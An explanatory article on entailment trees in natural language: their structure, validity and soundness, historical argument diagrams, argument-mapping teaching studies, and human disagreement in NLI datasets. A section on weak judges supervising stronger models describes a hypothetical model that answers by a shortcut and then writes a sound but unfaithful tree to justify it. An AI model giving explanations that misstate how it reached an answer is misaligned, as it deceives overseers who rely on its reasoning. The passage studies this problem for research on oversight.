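# Entailment trees and step-by-step proofs in natural language

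## What an entailment tree is and what checking one requires

An entailment tree is an argument in ordinary sentences, laid out to show which sentences support which. The main claim is at the top, and the few sentences from which it should follow are directly beneath it. Some of those have further supporting sentences beneath them, and the tree ends in sentences that its author uses without argument. The idea comes from research on question answering, where a program answers questions in English and people want to know why they should believe the answer. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues observed in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) that the programs of the time could point to a sentence or two of evidence but could rarely show how the answer followed from it. They published EntailmentBank, the first dataset of trees with more than one step.

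One of their examples, which Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, took up again to present a tree-building program, starts from the question "How might eruptions affect plants?" and the answer "They can cause plants to die". The whole tree is short:

- Eruptions can cause plants to die.
  - Eruptions block sunlight.
    - Eruptions produce ash clouds.
    - Ash blocks sunlight.
  - Plants will die without sunlight.

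The hypothesis is the sentence at the top, or root, of the tree. It restates the question and its proposed answer as one statement, so that there is a definite claim to prove. The leaf premises are "eruptions produce ash clouds", "ash blocks sunlight" and "plants will die without sunlight", and the tree contains no argument for them. "Eruptions block sunlight" is an intermediate conclusion, which follows from the two sentences about ash and then serves as a premise for the hypothesis. A step is one inference from a stated set of premises to one conclusion. This tree has two steps. The first ends in "eruptions block sunlight" and the second in the hypothesis.

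Hong and colleagues' program also received two true sentences that the tree does not use, "eruptions emit lava" and "plants have green leaves". The lava sentence could have started a different tree for the same hypothesis, since lava burns what it touches and plants grow on volcanoes. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, compare a hypothesis with several possible trees to a theorem with several proofs. They write a single step as p₁, …, pⱼ ⊨ h, meaning that the premises p₁ to pⱼ entail the conclusion h. They treat the question as context for the inference, so they add it to the ⊨ sign as a subscript.

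### When one sentence follows from others

Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators that each step should reach a conclusion that "a person would typically infer" from its premises. This relation is called textual entailment, and the task of recognizing it is also called natural-language inference (NLI). Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini used similar wording in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a contest they organized for language programs. They proposed that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from that of the text. They admitted that this definition was somewhat informal, and they assumed that readers share a language and background knowledge.

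A conclusion follows deductively only if it cannot be false while the premises are true. In a formal proof, the rules refer only to the form of the sentences, so a machine can check the proof without understanding the words. Textual entailment is looser in both respects. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini count "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" as entailing "Peugeot manufactures cars", although the reader has to know something about what car factories are for. They also accept inferences that are very probable but not certain. One of their texts reports that a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as an entailment, although in theory he could have survived into 1994.

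Whether a reader accepts a step can depend on what they already know. Suppose the leaf about plants had been "producers will die without sunlight", with "producer" in the ecologist's sense of an organism that makes its own food. A biologist would readily accept the step to the hypothesis, but a reader who did not know that plants are producers would not. A more careful author would add that fact as another leaf. Dalvi and colleagues leaned towards making such knowledge explicit. They wanted each step to make a single inference and the tree to include all the knowledge that a young child would need.

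Deduction allows some inferences that ordinary readers would not make and rules out others that they would. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues consider several definitions borrowed from formal logic and find counterexamples to each. A deep theorem follows deductively from its axioms, but no ordinary reader would infer it from them. A contradiction deductively implies everything, but nobody who reads that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York concludes anything about the capital of Texas. Ordinary readers do infer "some of the passengers died" from "most of the passengers survived", because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so, but that inference is not deductively valid.

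Korman and colleagues also want to amend the usual definition, so that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis from the text. The change matters to anyone who uses entailment to test arguments. If most readers fall for a fallacy, it counts as an entailment under the usual definition, which asks only what people would infer, but not under the amended one. However, a poll of readers can no longer settle whether the amended definition is met. Programs that judge entailment are mostly built without resolving this dispute. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that entailment has no fully formal definition and that modern systems learn it from examples, so in practice the standard is whatever the people who labelled the examples had in mind.

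### Valid steps, sound trees and faithful explanations

A step is valid if its premises, assuming they are true, are enough to establish its conclusion under the standard in use. Dalvi and colleagues call a tree valid when every node follows from its children, so a valid tree can still have false leaf premises. A sound tree is valid and has only true leaf premises.

The premises "all metals stick to magnets" and "copper is a metal" entail the conclusion "copper sticks to magnets". The step is valid, but the conclusion is false because the leaf about metals is false. If iron replaces copper, the conclusion is true even though that leaf is still false, so a correct answer at the root is poor evidence that the leaves are correct.

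A step can also be invalid when its leaves are true. Suppose an author starts from "the Moon orbits the Earth" and "the Moon is bright at night" and concludes that the Moon reflects light from the Sun. All three sentences are true, but the premises would also hold if the Moon produced its own light. A reader who already knows that the conclusion is correct can miss this kind of error.

A sound argument in deductive logic always has a true conclusion, but a sound entailment tree gives only a good reason to believe its root, because a step can pass as valid in textual entailment even when a true premise leads to a false conclusion. For example, the step from "Most of the passengers survived" to "some of the passengers died" may pass as valid, but the first sentence is also true if everyone lived.

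A sound tree also need not reflect how its author arrived at the answer, and a finished tree looks the same whichever way it was built. Forward chaining combines the available premises into new conclusions until one of these is the hypothesis. For the eruption tree, that means joining the two sentences about ash first and then adding the one about plants. Backward chaining starts from the hypothesis and looks for premises that would be enough to establish it. Given that plants die without sunlight, it still has to be shown that eruptions block sunlight, so the search next looks for premises that establish that sentence. Chain of thought, the free-form reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, has no required structure, so readers have to work out for themselves which sentences support which. Weir and colleagues remark that research on explanations of this kind sometimes lacks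 a clear definition of adequate support.

Any of these can leave a gap between the reasoning on the page and the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the property that written reasoning reports what actually led the model to its answer. Imagine a model that has picked up, from thousands of multiple-choice tests, that the longest option is usually correct. It meets a question about why plants need light, picks the longest option, which happens to be right, and on request writes a flawless tree about photosynthesis. The tree is sound. It is also unfaithful: had the longest option been wrong, the model would have picked it all the same and written some other tree in its defence. Reading the tree more closely will not expose this, and finding out takes experiments on the model. (Some papers call an explanation faithful when the answer follows from it, which is a matter of valid steps,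 and the photosynthesis tree would pass that test easily.)

Whether unfaithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A sound tree can show whether plants need light even if it is unfaithful, but an unfaithful tree is nearly useless for predicting how the model will behave on the next question.

### What a weaker judge could check

The trees also interest people who must supervise AI models more capable than themselves. A supervisor who does not know the right answer to a question cannot grade a model's answer against it. But a weak judge, meaning a person or model less capable than an argument's author, may still be able to check a short inference. Someone who does not know whether eruptions harm plants can see that if eruptions produce ash clouds and ash blocks sunlight, then eruptions block sunlight.

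The research organization Ought (2020) ran an experiment with human participants based on this hope. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each part. The judges never saw the review. Each looked at one step without seeing the others and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the subclaims or quotations beneath it. If the judges rated any step as probably invalid, the whole tree failed. Ought eventually wanted judges to spot-check experts' complex arguments in fields the judges know nothing about.

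Checking an entailment tree works only if the judge can tell valid steps from invalid ones, someone can verify the leaf premises, small errors do not build up from step to step, and the conclusion is the kind that premises can establish.

Short steps are easier to judge, but their flaws can still be hard to notice. The step about the Moon is as short as the steps about ash, but it fails because its premises don't rule out a Moon that shines by itself. A judge will notice this gap only by thinking of that possibility unprompted. An author more capable than the judge will also be better at writing steps that look right, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

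Leaves are easy to check when they are quotations, as in Ought's experiment, because anyone with the review can look them up. Weir and colleagues call a hypothesis grounded when a tree shows how it follows from texts in a given collection, but a reader must still decide how far to trust the collection. A leaf that a language model has written from memory comes with no source. Whoever writes a tree can also repair any doubtful step by stating the missing link as a premise. For example, adding "whatever orbits the Earth and is bright at night reflects sunlight" makes the step about the Moon valid. The judge must then check the new premise, which may be no easier than checking the original step, so valid steps alone are weak evidence for the conclusion.

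The eruption tree has the kind of small gap that can add up over several steps. "Eruptions block sunlight" follows from the sentences about ash only in the sense that an ash cloud dims the light over some area for some time. "Plants will die without sunlight" is about lasting darkness. A judge who sees only the step about ash will read "block" loosely and accept the step, while a judge who sees only the step to the hypothesis will probably read it as "block completely" and accept that step too. Neither has made an obvious mistake, yet the argument has moved from dimmer light to none. Korman and colleagues describe textual entailment as nontransitive, meaning that A can entail B, and B can entail C, while A does not entail C. In mathematics this is harmless and is even the reason for writing long proofs, since steps that are certain can lead a reader to a theorem that nobody would infer directly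 from the axioms. When steps are only probable, or words shift slightly in meaning, the leaves of the tree may not support its root.

Some conclusions cannot be settled by a short list of premises. One claim in Ought's experiment was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review makes it fairly clear that the reviewer meant immature adults (one of them is a college graduate). In Ought's illustrative figures for such cases, the claim is more than 60 percent likely given the quotation alone and less than 10 percent likely given the full text. Such an inference is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable but further information can overturn it. A judge may correctly find that the conclusion follows from the quotations and still end up believing something false. Other claims depend on the effect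 of a whole passage, as when a reviewer conveys that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, and quoting two or three sentences is not enough to support them. Judging whether a diagnosis is correct or a plan is safe is usually more like these cases than like the eruption example, because one fact from outside the tree can overturn the conclusion.

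## Argument diagrams and informal logic before machine-written proofs (1913 to the 2010s)

In 1913, John Henry Wigmore, an American law professor, published a method for drawing all the evidence in a case as a tree. He wanted to help lawyers prepare for trials, in which jurors must often reach a conclusion that one further fact could overturn. Each claimed fact is a numbered shape, a key gives the sentence for each number, and arrows run upward from the evidence to what it is meant to prove. The chart resembles an entailment tree, but it also includes objections, as Goodwin explains in *Wigmore's Chart Method* (2000). Wigmore put any explanation that would weaken an inference to its left, and the reasons for rejecting that explanation to its right.

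One of Wigmore's charts covers Commonwealth v. Umilian (1901), a case about the alleged murder of a man named Jedrusik. The branch that Goodwin reproduces concerns motive. Jedrusik had written to a priest under a false name, falsely claiming that Umilian already had a family in the old country. The priest at first refused to marry Umilian, which gave Umilian a reason to want revenge. The wedding later took place, which might have ended the grudge, so Wigmore put it on the left. On the right he put the reply that the two men still met every day and Umilian must have stayed resentful.

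The leaves of such a chart are mostly testimony. Goodwin points out that nobody at the trial needs to argue about whether the witness said it, since everyone in the courtroom heard it. Any argument about whether the witness was right belongs at the next step up the chart.

Wigmore almost never wrote down the general rule behind a step. If a lawyer argues that a witness is biased because he is related to one of the parties, the rule is that relatives give biased testimony. Wigmore thought adding this rule was useless, because the court would then have to decide whether to accept it, which is no easier than deciding whether to accept the original inference. (The extra premise that repaired the step about the Moon had the same drawback.) He preferred to look for other explanations of the evidence. Goodwin illustrates this with a man who has blood on his cloak and is accused of taking part in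 a stabbing. Finding out whether he had a nosebleed or had just sacrificed a chicken is much easier than estimating how often people with bloody cloaks have been involved in stabbings. This approach requires someone to think of the other explanations, which in a trial is the opposing lawyer's job.

The method works poorly for a single rival story, such as that someone else committed the murder and framed the accused, because the lawyer must repeat the story beside every piece of evidence. The charts also grew very large, and one student's was 37 feet long. Goodwin finds that the method had almost no influence on legal practice. The simpler tree diagrams in logic textbooks go back to Monroe Beardsley's *Practical Logic* (1950), and Beardsley seems never to have seen Wigmore's charts.

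### Toulmin's six parts and Walton's questions

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave the general rule a place of its own. He thought that logicians lost too much by sorting every argument into premises and conclusion, and he distinguished six parts. Suppose a visitor says, "Anna's car is gone, so she's presumably out." Under Toulmin's model the full argument might be:

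- Claim: Anna is out.
- Grounds (Toulmin also called them data): her car is not in the drive.
- Warrant, the rule that leads from the grounds to the claim: when Anna's car is gone, she has usually driven somewhere.
- Backing, the support for the warrant: her neighbours have watched her come and go for years, and nobody else drives the car.
- Qualifier, the strength of the claim: presumably.
- Rebuttal, a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply: the car is at the garage for repairs.

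Most of this fits into an entailment tree. The grounds and the warrant become two premises of one step, and the backing goes beneath the warrant. The qualifier has to be written into a sentence, so the hypothesis becomes "Anna is probably out". The rebuttal has no place in the tree. If the car is at the garage, Anna may still have gone out on foot, but the visitor has lost the reason for thinking she is out. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a summary from the British defence research laboratory, treats a rebuttal as something that contradicts the claim, which is too simple for this example. Later formal models of argument treat losing the reason for a claim separately from a direct contradiction.

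Toulmin also held that the right kind of backing depends on the field. A lawyer may back a warrant with a statute, while a biologist may use observations, so no purely formal test can determine whether an argument in either field is good.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, catalogued the common patterns of everyday argument, which he called schemes. He listed 26 in 1996, and according to *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining*, his compendium with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno had 96 by 2008. In one scheme, the argument from expert opinion, a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field says it is true. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which for expert opinion include whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, whether other experts agree and whether the opinion rests on evidence. In a passage in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal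 Logic* (2010), Walton says that someone who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion, but should still ask the critical questions first.

For a weak judge, the questions may be more useful than the schemes. In Walton's terms, the step about the Moon is an argument from sign, with brightness as the sign. One of the standard questions is whether something else could account for the sign, such as a Moon that shines by itself. A judge who has the list does not have to come up with that question, but must still recognize the scheme and know enough astronomy to answer.

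### Linked and convergent premises

"Socrates is human" gives no support to "Socrates is mortal" without "all humans are mortal". These premises are linked, meaning they support the conclusion only together. Convergent premises are separate reasons for the same conclusion. For example, someone might advise a friend against buying a house because the roof leaks and the commute takes two hours. If the seller repairs the roof, the commute still counts against the house. Hitchcock (2015) credits the distinction to Stephen Thomas, who introduced it in 1977, and notes that it has become standard in textbooks. It matters most to someone looking for flaws in an argument. *The TRUE Test of Linkage* (Vorobej, 1994) starts from the intuition that linked arguments are especially vulnerable to local criticism, since one bad premise can defeat the whole reason.

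An entailment step represents only linked premises, because the premises must together be enough to establish the conclusion. The leaking roof and the long commute, even together, do not establish that the friend should not buy the house. If an author adds the premise "a house with a leaking roof and a two-hour commute is not worth this price", the step becomes valid, but the two reasons become linked, so the step fails once the seller repairs the roof. The added premise also reduces the author's weighing of the two drawbacks to a single leaf, which the judge can only accept or reject.

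When each reason would be enough by itself, as with the ash and the lava in the eruption example, the author can write two trees. A judge who sees only the ash tree and finds a flaw in it has refuted one argument, but the other may still establish the hypothesis. Court cases more often rest on many pieces of evidence that are weak individually but strong when combined. Wigmore drew these as linked too, although Umilian's threats against Jedrusik would be evidence of hatred even if nobody had written to the priest.

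Logicians have not agreed on how to tell linked arguments from convergent ones. Conway (1991), in *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments*, argued that nobody had drawn the distinction in a way that was both clear and important. Walton compared the proposed tests and preferred Robert Yanal's, but according to *R. Yanal's "Linked and Convergent Reasons – Again"*, Yanal later conceded that his test violates many of the conditions such a test was supposed to meet. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) suggests that for some arguments there may be no fact about which kind they are. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, still call the problem unsolved. The clear cases, such as Socrates and the house, are enough to show what an entailment step leaves out.

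Beginners find even the clear cases hard. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy reports that the most common mistake in his course was to draw linked premises as separate reasons. He recommends two rules devised by Neil Thomason. The first requires every meaningful term in the conclusion to appear in each reason for it. The second requires every meaningful term in a premise to appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. The step about the Moon fails the first rule because neither premise mentions reflection or the Sun. But the rules only check whether terms recur, not whether the argument is valid. For example, "some birds can fly" and "penguins are birds" pass both rules as premises for "penguins can fly".

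### Relevance, acceptability and sufficiency

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed a broader test in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). The premises of a good argument must be relevant to the conclusion, acceptable to a reasonable audience, and together sufficient for the conclusion. Hitchcock (2014) notes in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation* that Johnson and Blair sorted fallacies by the criterion each one violated, as irrelevant reasons, problematic premises or hasty conclusions.

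Sufficiency is close to the validity of a step, and acceptability has the role that the truth of the leaves has in a sound tree. Acceptability differs from truth because people can have good reason to believe a false premise and no evidence for a true one. A judge without independent access to the facts can realistically assess only acceptability. Relevance is an additional requirement, since adding "plants have green leaves" to a valid step about ash clouds leaves the step valid even though the new premise is irrelevant.

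Critics objected that Johnson and Blair never specified how much support is sufficient. Blair replied that the standard depends on the situation. This seems right, since a smell of smoke is reason enough to clear a building but not to convict someone of arson. But it creates a problem when separate judges each assess a single step. A judge who sees only "there is a smell of smoke, so there is a fire" cannot tell which standard to apply, and two careful judges could disagree because they imagined different uses for the step. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair concluded that the three criteria still have a place, but in much-modified roles. In 2024, researchers used them to label entailment steps.

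### Teaching with argument maps

From the late 1990s, philosophers at the University of Melbourne built a course around argument mapping, the drawing of arguments as boxes and arrows. Students used a program called Reason!Able to map short texts and evaluate the reasoning in them. In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004) tested 232 first-year students before and after the 12-week course, using two versions of the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. The average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4, a gain of 0.80 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94). A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 79th percentile.

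The study had no control group. From other studies, van Gelder and colleagues estimated that the students would have gained about 0.3 standard deviations in the semester anyway, which leaves about 0.5 for the course. Students who spent more time practising with the software gained more, but the correlation was only about 0.3, and the students had chosen how much to practise.

Tim van Gelder had developed both the method and the software, so his enthusiasm might have explained the result. To test this, Twardy, a sceptic from Monash University with little teaching experience, took over the lectures. His students gained 0.72 standard deviations, so van Gelder was evidently not essential to the result.

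Results at Monash itself were weaker. Monash University's *The Monash Critical Thinking Study* (2013) reports on a course that changed its teaching method each semester from 2004 onwards. On the California test, 41 students who used Reason!Able gained 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero, against 0.19 for 65 students in the standard version. On a second test, the Reason!Able group gained only 0.04, while the standard group gained 0.27. The largest gain on the California test, 0.45, came from 43 students whose mapping program marked each box right or wrong as they worked. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes this program. The groups were small and took the course in different semesters, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the study cannot reliably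 rank the methods.

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished, and found an average gain of about 0.7. The 15 studies with the most intensive mapping averaged 0.85. A meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching in general, from primary school to adulthood, found an average effect of 0.30 (summarized in Clearing House Unterricht, 2023). A later review, *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, also reports that the largest improvements were mainly in computer-assisted mapping courses.

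These comparisons overstate the benefit of mapping by an unknown amount. Van Gelder's 2015 chapter puts the ordinary gain from a semester at university at 0.11, far below the 0.3 in the 2004 paper, and a lower baseline makes the course look more effective. He also writes that nobody had yet run a large randomized trial. Smaller controlled studies did exist. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, divided 81 psychology students among mapping, outlining and a control group. Their second study, *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (2012), compared a mapping course with no instruction for 74 students, so it cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of being taught at all. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concluded that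 most critical thinking tests fall short of psychometric standards, and that even the reliable ones may measure little beyond intelligence or careful reading.

Any gain in critical thinking from mapping was measured after months of practice, on multiple-choice questions that students answered without a map. A person checking an entailment tree is given the structure and may have had no training, so the test scores don't measure how often that person would accept a bad step or reject a good one. Rider and Thomason (2008) believe that mapping helps students criticize arguments, and they call for proper experiments. Twardy's impression from the classroom is mildly encouraging, since his students often overlooked a missing premise in their own maps, because they supplied it in their heads, but easily saw such gaps in someone else's. A researcher could test whether maps help people check arguments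 by planting flaws in a set of arguments, giving some readers the prose and others the maps, and counting how many flaws each group finds and how many good steps it wrongly rejects.

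## Human disagreement over whether one sentence follows from others (2005 to 2026)

The 2005 contest on recognizing textual entailment was based on what people would typically infer from a text, and linguists soon objected that this was too loose. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, distinguished what a text strictly implies, what the writer's choice of words suggests, and what readers add from general knowledge. The inference about Peugeot, for example, depends on general knowledge, and the one about the surviving passengers depends on what writers usually leave unsaid. The contest used one label for all three kinds, so a program's overall score would not show which kinds it handled well and which it handled badly.

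Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, defended the loose definition on practical grounds. In *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. He also wanted the labelling to feel natural to people with no training. For example, a customer who complains that a music player skips during playback has evidently set the player up, and a company that sorts complaints wants a program to draw that conclusion, whatever kind of inference it is.

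Later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach. In SNLI and MNLI, two widely used collections of sentence pairs, ordinary online workers labeled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. Each pair in the portions set aside for testing has five labels, and the majority label became the official answer. Using the majority label makes less sense if the workers who disagreed had good reasons and weren't just making mistakes.

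### Disagreement that more votes do not settle

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether annotators in the minority were simply making mistakes. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and collected nearly 20,000 new ratings on a sliding scale. If every pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should cluster around a single point. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted the rest twice, once with a single bell curve and once with as many curves as the data seemed to need. Extra curves that captured only noise would not help predict the ten ratings held back.

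Most pairs needed only one curve. For about 20 percent, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. Where the extra curves made a difference, they usually improved predictions of the held-back ratings, so a new group of raters would probably split in much the same way. In one disputed pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful.

In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski swapped one word in sentences from Wikipedia and showed raters either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by the altered sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Raters who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one may or may not involve the other. Among raters who saw a paragraph about boating on a particular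 canal, one group leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. The variance could also have risen because longer texts are more tiring to judge, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory. Still, it gives reason to doubt that judges would agree more about a step if they could see the rest of the tree.

The largest collection of repeated labels is ChaosNLI, from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* by Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020). It has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, all chosen because only three of their five original labels agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music.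 The official label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral.

In that case, more votes corrected a majority that had arisen by chance in a small sample, but in others they only made the split clearer. Another premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Such pairs are less common in the original datasets than in ChaosNLI, which left out the easy ones. The pairs whose majority label changed make up about 4 percent of the full SNLI development set and about 5 percent of the full MNLI development set.

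### Probabilities instead of labels

Some of the disagreement arises because people have to force a graded judgment into three boxes. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, asked workers instead how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise. They collected answers for 61,597 SNLI pairs, using a slider with finer steps near 0 and 100 percent, where people are most sensitive to small differences. Given "a man is singing into a microphone", these were some of the average estimates:

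| Hypothesis | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

SNLI labels all four as neutral. The pairs it labels as entailment also vary in how probable workers judged them. For example, given "a boy hits a ball, with a bat", the workers put the probability of "the kid is playing in a baseball game" at 78 percent. Two people could agree on that figure and still choose different labels because one of them requires near certainty for entailment.

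A probability is more informative than a label for someone checking an argument, but people disagree about probabilities too. When Chen and colleagues had three more workers rate pairs from the development set, the new averages correlated with the old ones at about 0.70. The averages can also hide disagreement. Each pair had only two or three raters, so a score of 50 percent might come from two people who were both unsure, or from one who was certain the hypothesis was true and another who was certain it was false.

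### One sentence with two readings

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave nine workers the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple". Five workers chose neutral and four chose contradiction. Both labels are defensible because the premise has two readings. If John and Anna are married to each other, the hypothesis contradicts the premise, and all nine workers chose contradiction when the premise was reworded that way. If each of them is married to somebody, they may or may not be a couple, and seven workers chose neutral with that wording.

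The pair belongs to AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 examples, about 35 percent of them ambiguous. Linguistics students reworded most of the ambiguous sentences, writing a separate version for each reading. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.12 on the ambiguous examples and 0.67 on the reworded ones. Ambiguity was therefore the main source of disagreement on these examples, but Liu and colleagues had chosen them for being ambiguous, so the result does not show how much of the disagreement in ordinary datasets comes from ambiguity.

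The same sentence could make a step in an entailment tree ambiguous. Suppose an author concludes that John and Anna may file a joint tax return from "John and Anna are married" and "people who are married to each other may file a joint tax return". Most readers would accept the step without noticing that John and Anna could be married to other people. A judge who does notice can ask the author to add "to each other" to the first premise. The step is then valid, and whoever checks the leaves has a more definite claim to verify.

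### Four causes of disagreement

People give different labels for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies. One is ambiguity, which the author can fix by rewording. Another is different background knowledge, as with the biologist who knows that plants are producers, and in that case the author can add the missing fact as a premise.

Differences in strictness are harder to remove. Everyone who labelled the headphones pair presumably knew what headphones are for and that people sometimes wear them in silence. The seven who chose entailment probably needed less certainty than the other 93. Instructions can set a threshold, but people still have to judge whether a pair meets it. Nie and colleagues told their workers to choose entailment only if the statement was "definitely correct", and half of them chose it for the parachute pair.

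Carelessness also causes disagreement. About 40 percent of the people who wanted to label SNLI and MNLI pairs for ChaosNLI failed an entrance test of five easy examples. Those who passed were still tested as they worked, with hidden pairs on which more than 95 percent of people agree, and their accuracy on these levelled off at around 92 percent. These errors are scattered, so a majority vote removes most of them, but when a sentence is ambiguous, a vote only shows which reading is more popular.

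People sometimes make mistakes even when they are paying attention. In phrases such as "began the book", the reader has to supply the missing activity, perhaps reading or writing. Linguists call this *complement coercion*. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes disagreement over such sentences to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, and reports that typically only one of the labels was correct. The step about the Moon goes wrong for the same reason. If most readers fail to think of the other scenario, a majority vote will select the wrong label.

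VariErr, a dataset from 2024, is an attempt to separate errors from legitimate variation. Annotators labelled 500 pairs from MNLI and wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round they judged whether each explanation, their own included, supported its label. A label counted as an error if annotators rejected their own explanation for it, and as legitimate if they stood by it, even when others had chosen differently. This should catch most slips, but it is less reliable when an annotator has overlooked a possible scenario, because someone who still hasn't thought of it will stand by the original explanation.

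### Whether models can predict the split

A standard NLI model assigns a probability to each of the three labels. For the models of 2019 and 2020, an output of 60 percent entailment and 40 percent neutral was not a reliable forecast of how people would divide. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the probabilities from BERT, a language model of the time, depended more on the dataset than on the particular pair. On one dataset the model nearly always divided its probability among several labels, while on SNLI it usually put nearly all the probability on a single label.

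Nie and colleagues tested nine models on ChaosNLI, comparing their predictions with how a panel of people split across the three labels. On the MNLI pairs, all nine models were slightly further from the panel's split than a guess of one third for each label. The models did better than that guess on the SNLI pairs, but a second panel of 100 people came far closer to the first panel's split on both sets. Models that predicted the majority label more accurately did not reliably predict the split better.

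In 2023, GPT-4 also had difficulty predicting which readings a sentence allows. Workers judged 32 percent of its rewordings of ambiguous sentences correct, compared with 90 percent of those in AmbiEnt. All of these models are much weaker than those of 2026, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones. Research on the problem has continued. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for detecting ambiguity in NLI, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) concerns judgments that people give on a scale.

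Even a perfect forecast of readers' judgments would have limited use in checking an argument. If 60 of 100 readers would accept a step, that is a good reason to recheck it, but it doesn't show whether the 60 or the 40 are right.

### Steps with several premises

A step in an entailment tree usually has two or three premises, which gives people more to disagree about. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) measured agreement in two existing collections of such steps. One has labels for about 3,700 steps written by Entailer, a program that builds entailment trees, and the other has labels for about 24,400 steps written by the language model GPT-3.

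| Steps written by | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This correction for chance matters when one label is much more common than the other. If 80 percent of labels are "valid", two people who label at random in that proportion will agree on 68 percent of steps.

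Weir and colleagues blame the instructions, which essentially asked whether the reasoning "goes wrong". A step from their own collection shows how much this leaves to the reader. It concludes that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide, from the premises that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All of these sentences are true, so a reader looking for an error may not find one, but a reader who asks whether the premises are enough will notice that they never connect erosion with the widening. Agreement was higher under a stricter protocol that Weir and colleagues wrote, and most of the remaining disputes were slips.

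### What split labels do to a checker's score

Disagreement among people limits how well any checker can score against their labels. Suppose a share *p* of competent readers would call a step valid. A checker that gives the majority's answer matches the label of one randomly chosen reader with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), and no checker given only the step can do better. Two randomly chosen readers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

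If readers choose between "valid" and "invalid" and agree 70 percent of the time, the best possible score against single labels is between 70 and about 82 percent. It is 70 percent if readers are unanimous on 40 percent of the steps and evenly split on the rest, because the checker can match every label on the unanimous steps but only half the labels on the others. It is about 82 percent if every step divides readers roughly 82 to 18. Raw agreement alone isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, so a checker that scores 70 percent could be at the best possible score or about 12 points below it.

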